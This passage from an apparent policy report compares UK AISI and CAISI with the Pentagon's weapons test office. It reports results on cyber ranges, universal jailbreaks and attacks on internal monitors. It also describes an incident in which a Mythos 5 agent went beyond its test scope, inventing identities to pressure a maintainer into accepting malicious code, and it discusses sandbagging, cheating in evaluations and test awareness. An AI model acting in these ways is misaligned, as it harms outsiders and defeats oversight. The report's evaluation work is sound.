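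Each of these challenges tests only one skill, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring its network to fully controlling it. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

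These April results could understate or overstate how well the model would do in real attacks. The testers stopped each run at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, while performance was still improving. But the ranges had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Anthropic had already decided against a general release, and the test supported that decision.

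In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on both ranges, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By December the institute had results from a much harder range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
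| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 76%, even allowing for luck.

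Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The builders had deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but they left none in this one and followed many practices that security experts recommend.

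AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in every time they finished a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attack, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The paper calls this a rapid advance since April.

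There were still no human defenders, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as an intruder already inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence that they can move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

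UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, before its release and with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on November 17 and told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want more help with security work. It is unclear how much UK AISI's test contributed to these measures. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", in September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a model that could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. UK AISI contributed by reaching the same conclusion with a test that OpenAI had not designed.

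The institute also estimates how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. In November 2025 it thought the length doubled every 8 months, which would make tasks 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

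### Getting past the safeguards

Many of these tests measure what a model can do with its cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's red team also tests whether safeguards work. It looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a whole class of requests it should refuse. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later.

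Developers have fixed many of the weaknesses. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the red team began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, including those of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user. OpenAI said it received more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. After British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to evade Anthropic's filters, the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

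Government testers can't always check whether a developer's fixes work. In April 2026 the British institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

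The hours experts need to break a system's safeguards are a rough measure of its safety. Government testers often have help from the developer, so a criminal without that help might need longer. But in February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, each new attack takes far less expert time. The institute has since begun attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch models they run internally.

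### How far behind are open models?

Safeguards do little to protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. UK AISI therefore compared the hacking skills of open and closed models to see how soon a dangerous ability would become available without restrictions. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

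Open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier on The Last Ones, a cyber range. The Decoder reports in *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* that a full-length run on such a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with the DeepSeek model. The institute did not tune its tests for the open models, so these models may be slightly closer to the frontier than it measured.

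If the gap holds, safeguards on a closed model delay the spread of a given hacking skill by roughly half a year. This estimate is useful to officials, and no single developer is well placed to make it, because each has a stake in how its models compare with its rivals'. Unlike OpenAI after a jailbreak, the developer of an open model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### CAISI's smaller public record

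By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published only a few. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. With so few published, the number of evaluations is a poor guide to their quality.

CAISI's best-known report, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

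Eric Hartford, who develops modified versions of open models, called the report a political attack and objected that it offered no evidence of a backdoor or stolen data. That is a fair criticism of the alarm around the report, but it doesn't undermine the jailbreak results. CAISI ran the downloaded models on its own servers, so anyone with enough hardware could check its figures for DeepSeek. The comparison between countries is weaker, because a company can add filters to a model it hosts, while a downloaded model has only the refusals it learned in training. CAISI also scored how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which requires more judgment than checking whether a program works.

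In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is a little shorter, but it covers only cyber skills, whereas CAISI's covered several subjects. In July the two bodies published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills.

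Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Even if that count is right, CAISI may have found some that the cards leave out. Developers choose what to put in a system card, and CAISI may have given them findings that neither side wants to publish.

The clearest public example of CAISI finding something a developer had missed is more than a year old. In 2025, CAISI discovered two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made them harmless. CAISI's testers then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the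 problem within one business day.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a test in which AI agents attacked real people and organizations. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all runs within an hour, but the agents' unauthorized activity had begun as early as July 25.

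AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a long effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

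The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment. The testers had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, but some agents behaved the same way even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs as they happened. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough.

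The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and more checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It kept internet access off during the Zero Energy test, which suggests it had learned the main lesson. But the setup mistake in that test shows it still had trouble checking its own work, partly because it used new and complicated ranges, where the testers may be the first to discover their own errors.

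The incident also led to a useful new test. In September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The two results are compatible, because a model could behave better in everyday coding and worse on very hard hacking tasks. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would not learn that Astra might behave worse on such hacking tasks.

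### What a test can miss

A model may score too low because of poor tools or too little time. A newer worry is that it may recognize the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

In a 2025 UK AISI exercise, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to find them using ten detection methods. The second team could not reliably tell these models from honest ones. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra can underperform without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result does not show that it normally hides its abilities.

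Models can also learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026 the institute tested an AI agent in an isolated environment and took steps to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

Awareness of being tested matters most when testers are studying how a model chooses to behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two models often refused to do the work. The result is reassuring only if the models behaved as they would in a real company. When the institute replayed the July incident this autumn, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they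 also said more often that they were being tested. It is therefore hard to know how much they had really improved.

High scores can mislead too. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which gives testers one more reason to examine what the model did as well as its score.

Companies don't tell the institute how they train their top models, so its researchers can't check whether a model was trained on problems much like those in a test. If it was, a good result may not carry over to other situations. OpenAI could address this in its own report by identifying which of its alignment tests it built after training.

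UK AISI has been open with ministers about these limits. On November 29, 2026, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the prime minister a letter about the speed of AI development. They wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They also thought, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

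The letter also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even an excellent testing body can tell ministers that a model broke into a network or that a safeguard failed, but it has no test that could show a much more capable model to be safe.

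### Which standards the testers have met

The clearest evidence that UK AISI finds what developers missed is in safeguards, where both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products after its reports. In cyber capability, it can produce tests equivalent to a developer's own and reach its own conclusion. It did this with Zero Energy before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, although *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had relayed reports in September that both companies might keep new models from the institute. There is less evidence that it finds cyber abilities the developers don't know about, since OpenAI had already described Astra's cyber abilities in much the same terms as the institute.

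UK AISI has also found something about whether models stay within their instructions that a developer's summary left out, but only in one kind of scenario and after an accident of its own. Its work on persuasion is broader. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its researchers and academic partners measured how well 19 models could change the political views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

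CAISI has met the highest standard in at least one case, the security of ChatGPT Agent. Its evaluation of DeepSeek showed that it can run a wide range of standard tests on models anyone can download. Its staff can probably judge an American developer's safety report, but CAISI has published too little for outsiders to tell how often it repeats the developers' tests or finds something new.

The public evidence is thinnest on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. UK AISI has shown that it can defeat safeguards against biological misuse. In October 2026 it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it. Neither result shows how much a frontier model would help someone make a weapon. If either government has tested that, it has good reason to keep the results secret.

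## Independence of the tester from those with a stake in the result

When a government keeps test results secret, the public has to trust the people who ran the tests. Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, but they can also use it to hide embarrassing results. Whether testers deserve trust depends partly on who wants a particular result and what power those people have over the testers.

The company that made the product wants it to pass. The department that ordered it or promotes the industry usually does too, because its officials have committed money and their reputations. Political leaders have their own interests, such as a promise to deliver weapons quickly or a wish to see American AI beat Chinese AI.

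Testers can be independent of the maker and still depend on the buyer. Each American armed service has a test agency whose officers don't work for the contractors. But they "ultimately answer to the service" that wants the weapon, as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, put it in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* Independent analysts reached bleak conclusions about the GPS ground system OCX, but the Air Force gave the Pentagon's leaders a rosier version.

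### The Pentagon's operational test office

In 1983 Congress tried to solve this problem with a law. Soldiers and Marines had died in Vietnam with jammed M16 rifles, which the military had issued despite known faults. More recently, an Army anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had done badly in tests. Congress worried that the services tested weapons poorly and didn't give it the information it needed, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.

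The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, as MeriTalk reported. The law requires the president to choose a director based on fitness for the job, regardless of party. The president can remove a director but must give Congress the reasons. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, so the officials who buy weapons can't filter the findings first.

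The law defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat when typical troops use it. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) contrasts this with developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its specification. For example, a radio could meet every specification and still fail an operational test because a tired soldier can't work it in the dark.

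The office mostly supervises tests that the services run. For a major program, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The director puts the program on an oversight list. The office has a legal duty to cover every major program, and the director can add others.
2. The service's test agency writes a test plan. Testing can't start until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing.
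3. Ordinary troops use the weapon in the test. The contractor's employees may take part only in ways they would in a war.
4. The director tells the defense secretary and Congress whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. The Pentagon can't approve full-rate production until Congress has this report.
5. The director also sends Congress an annual report on all this testing, including an unclassified version.

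The director can't veto a weapon, so the office's influence depends on whether anyone acts on its reports. In an early success for the new office, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York gun in 1985 after tests the office had overseen. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on the gun.

### What the testers said about the F-35

The F-35, a fighter built by Lockheed Martin, is the Pentagon's largest weapons program, and software controls most of what it can do in combat. In July 2015 the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready to fight. That month Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, wrote that a recent trial aboard a ship was not a real operational test and could not show that the aircraft was effective. The Air Force declared its own version ready in August 2016. Within days Gilmore warned that the program was "not on a path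 toward success" because it would not deliver all the planned software on time, but neither service withdrew its declaration.

The full operational test lasted until September 2023, partly because the testers needed a realistic simulator. Pilots can't fly against dozens of modern air defenses on an American test range. In 2015 the program gave up on Lockheed's simulator and turned to one the government would build. The Defense Science Board reported that the government owns the new simulator's interfaces, and that engineers check it by comparing real flights with simulations of the same missions. Switching simulators made the testers less dependent on Lockheed, but it took years.

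By the time the testers finished, Lockheed had delivered more than 900 aircraft. DOT&E, the operational test office, issued its final report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. Officials followed the sequence the law requires, but the law restricts only full-rate production. The Pentagon had bought all those aircraft as "low-rate" production, so the decision the test was supposed to inform no longer mattered much.

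The same thing happened with the next upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), which gives the aircraft a more powerful computer and new software. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets because TR-3 wasn't ready. It started again a year later, although the jets still couldn't fight. According to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025), GAO found that the Pentagon resumed partly to avoid leaving potentially more than 100 aircraft, worth about $9 billion, parked at the factory.

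In early 2025 the testers reported "no improvement" in the F-35 program's record of developing and testing software on schedule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. They expected proper operational testing of TR-3 to begin about two years after the first deliveries. The program office told Defense One (2025) that it was still working to deliver TR-3's combat capability that year.

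It didn't succeed in fiscal 2025. No F-35 with TR-3 delivered by the end of September 2025 was ready for combat, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported that the testers called the new software "predominately unusable" for most of the year.

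The Pentagon's decision to take the jets may have been reasonable, since pilots could train in them and a long halt would have disrupted the factory. But the testers had warned about the software, and they turned out to be right. Their independence let them give that warning in public, but it gave them no power over deliveries.

### Weapons that testers could hack

Officials can also dismiss a test as unrealistic. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018) reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017, in which the Pentagon's testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon system under development that they tested, often with simple tools. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third made its own message appear on the operators' screens.

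The program officials GAO interviewed nevertheless believed their systems were secure and discounted some of the test results. They objected that the testers had access or inside knowledge that a real attacker would lack. National Security Agency officials replied that testers get a head start to make up for tight limits on time and money that real attackers don't have.

The officials' objection is reasonable up to a point. UK AISI's Zero Energy test also gave the attackers a head start, but the institute plans further tests to see how much that mattered. Some weapons programs, by contrast, left the faults in place, and GAO described one that had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses an earlier test had found. GAO didn't name the systems, for security reasons, so outsiders couldn't press any particular program to fix its weaknesses.

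### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff beforehand, so the order cut the total by about half and the civilians by almost two-thirds. Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the reduction at 74% and says the number of authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganization, gives a lower starting figure of 89 posts:

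| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team was almost back to its old size by January 2026, while the land warfare team still had only about a quarter of its posts.

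In his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He wrote that the office would still do everything the law required and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In November he put the wider policy more bluntly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he thought waiting for new weapons put troops in more danger than receiving imperfect ones.

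Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics* reported that some former defense officials agreed the cuts could speed up fielding, but feared losing an "honest broker". There is less evidence that the office was causing the delays. Responsible Statecraft reported that independent assessments had found no undue delay or expense from the office's testing. Nine months before the order, the Defense Science Board had considered merging the office with other Pentagon testers. It concluded that none of the reorganizations it studied was likely to speed up testing, and recommended keeping the office separate to protect its independence.

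The last two directors before the cuts, Schmidt and Guertin, objected publicly in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025). They agreed that testing had to become faster and more automated, but warned that if the Pentagon cut its human testers before automated tools were reliable, it could be left without either. They also argued that less testing could slow the adoption of new weapons, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. Former directors tend to value their old office, but they also know better than most people what its staff did.

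### What had changed by 2026

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after several years of little change. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that the office had dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle, although Congress had created the office partly because of an earlier faulty rifle.

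Before the cuts, the office had about three programs for each authorized civilian post. In January 2026 it had almost four. If the list of programs had stayed at 265, it would have had nearly six, so the shorter list hides much of the effect of the cuts.

Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) highlights electronic warfare as one of those fields. The oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons, and staff feared that the services would use that route to avoid tests. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank had let them deal with the services' generals almost as equals.

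Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, including help from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs a federally funded research center. The institute managed the office's test data, so staff lost access to it for about two months. Even a testing office that is independent of manufacturers like Lockheed can depend on an outside supplier to do its work.

GAO found no case in which the cuts caused the office to miss a fault in a weapon that reached troops. That is only slightly reassuring, because such faults may take years to appear, and fewer people are now looking for them. The office also published its harsh F-35 findings ten months after the order, so the smaller staff had not stopped it from criticizing a major program. But in the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade asserts the office's independence while also promising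 to support Hegseth's acquisition strategy. Hegseth had appointed Quade in the same order that cut the staff.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and readers now officially need a military identity card to access them. Defense News (2026) reported a defense official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Amy Henninger, the office's director, led the move, according to OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026).

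AI does make it easier to piece such information together, but foreign intelligence services had years to copy the old reports, and anyone with the exact web address could still open many of them. POGO has put copies online. Whether the public will see the next report matters more. The law requires an unclassified version that needs no special handling, and Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth when the office will comply.

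Politicians and officials of both parties have tried to weaken the office before. Opponents in Congress tried to abolish it in the mid-1990s, and the Pentagon under President Biden tried to restrict its annual reports but gave up after a public backlash. Congress protected the office both times by leaving the law unchanged, but the law sets no minimum number of staff. Congress told the defense secretary in the fiscal 2026 defense act to request enough money for the director to do the job, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027.

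### Testers who can't do without the maker

Testers also lose independence if they don't understand the product, because they have to rely on the maker to explain it. Nearly 10,000 people work in test and evaluation across the Pentagon, according to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025). About 80% are civilians, and engineers are the largest group. The field doesn't require a bachelor's degree, though some occupations within it may.

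The two levels of mandatory training total about 173 hours, and people have up to five years to complete the higher one. Much of this training covers how the Pentagon buys and tests weapons in general. Specialist knowledge is supposed to come from separate credentials, but by July 2025 only one, in the statistics of test design, was fully available, and another 16 were in preparation.

The Defense Science Board found in 2024 that these testers would struggle to keep up with new technology, and that the Pentagon had trouble hiring and keeping them. It recommended more university courses and temporary postings in industry. The postings would bring in knowledge but could create the conflicts of interest that worry critics of short tours at AI testing bodies. The Pentagon's training figures don't show how good its best testers are. In the tests GAO described in 2018, the teams that broke into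 weapons evidently had the skills they needed, but program officials ignored some of their findings.

### CAISI and the White House

CAISI is legally independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it depends on them for early access. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and no law protects it the way one protects the operational test office. It therefore had little defense when the White House took more interest in its work.

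In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order on AI testing. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. CAISI could continue testing and share its results within the government. But a month later it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If CAISI can publish on Chinese models but not American ones, readers will get a misleading picture even if every report is accurate.

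The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to the report that Reuters relayed in October. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited those two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, two former government officials said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

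Critics fear the White House will change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and possibly more money. They have a point, because CAISI is small, has had no permanent director since July, and has little influence if nobody senior reads its work. UK AISI gets much of its influence from the prime minister's attention.

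Both predictions could come true, since the people who can give CAISI more influence can also keep its findings from everyone else. Cairncross reportedly helped stop the publications and would now supervise some of CAISI's senior staff. So far the critics have better evidence. CAISI's reports on American models have stopped, while the extra influence is still mostly hoped for, and the White House had asked for a bigger CAISI budget before the October move. Nobody has shown that an official altered a finding, but without published reports outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

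The operational test office has a safeguard that CAISI lacks. Its director also works close to a powerful political leader, the defense secretary, but must by law report to Congress, so Congress learns of a finding even if the secretary ignores it.

### Why UK AISI still publishes

UK AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could probably stop its publications as quickly as the White House stopped CAISI's. Yet it still publishes results that embarrass powerful companies, such as its jailbreaks of their models. It also published a detailed account of its own failures in the July incident.

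Ministers have practical reasons to let the institute publish its work. Being able to publish helps it attract researchers, and some would probably leave if they couldn't. The institute's reputation abroad also depends on published work.

British ministers also risk relatively little by letting the institute criticize AI models, because most of the leading developers are American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Britain has less at stake in the success of these companies than the United States does. A harder test of the institute's independence would come if it found that a model the British government had bought for its own departments was unsafe.

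If ministers suppressed such a finding, Parliament might never learn of it. When the Pentagon hid its weapons reports, Warren and Norcross could cite the law that requires an unclassified version. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, but they don't appear to have a similar law to cite.

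## Access to models and authority to act on results

A law requiring CAISI to publish its test results would let Congress see them. But it wouldn't force a company to share a model with the testers, or stop a company from releasing one they thought was dangerous. Testers also need access to models, and someone needs the authority to act on the results.

### Levels of access and authority

Access has roughly four levels, and each lets testers answer questions that they couldn't answer before:

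1. Through the public interface, testers can try to break a model's safeguards, but when it refuses a task they can't tell whether it would have been able to do it.
2. With a version that has no safeguards, they can measure what the model is able to do.
3. With internal records and training information, they can learn whether the model practiced on problems like those in the test, and what went wrong in the company's own trials.
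4. With staff inside the company, they can see how it uses a model before outsiders know the model exists. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power stations for similar reasons.

An evaluation body with the least authority can only advise. One that can also publish its findings puts some pressure on the company through its customers and the press. Stronger legal powers let a government demand information, delay a release or forbid it. The Pentagon's operational test office, for example, can delay full-rate production of a weapon but can't forbid it.

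| Body | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Unreleased models, often without safeguards, if the company agrees | Advises and publishes |
| CAISI | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, if the company agrees | Advises; stopped publishing its assessments of American models in June 2026 |
| US Commerce Department | Mainly through CAISI | Can forbid exports and access by foreigners |
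| EU AI Office | Can demand models and documents by law | Can demand information, restrict models and seek fines |

Technical skill can't make up for missing access to a model. UK AISI couldn't check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because OpenAI supplied a wrongly configured version. In *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security research nonprofit, says his group identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, where only the developers can manage them.

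### The American agreements

The United States government briefly had a legal right to some of this information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War industrial law, that required companies training the largest models to share certain safety results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

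CAISI now relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

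The agreements cover the leading American developers, but a company that stopped supplying models would not break any law. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the new agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

The day after CAISI's announcement, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order that would let companies release models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but the order Trump signed on June 2 gave no agency that power over AI models and said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing.

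The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

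PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a review before public release. The government may see a model earlier than that, because companies often give partners a model well before the public gets it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. Even a full month would be too short to build a test like Zero Energy, which took UK AISI five months, so testers would have to rely mostly on tests they already had.

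The order gives CAISI no role by name. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models the framework covers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of the bodies officials must consult. As worded, the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The finished framework may be broader, but outsiders can't check. The administration completed it in August and did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

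### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could remove a model from the market without a licensing law. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for general use, had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only selected organizations could use it for defensive security work.

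Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. CAISI also seems to have tested the model only days before the ban, according to Transformer.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern.

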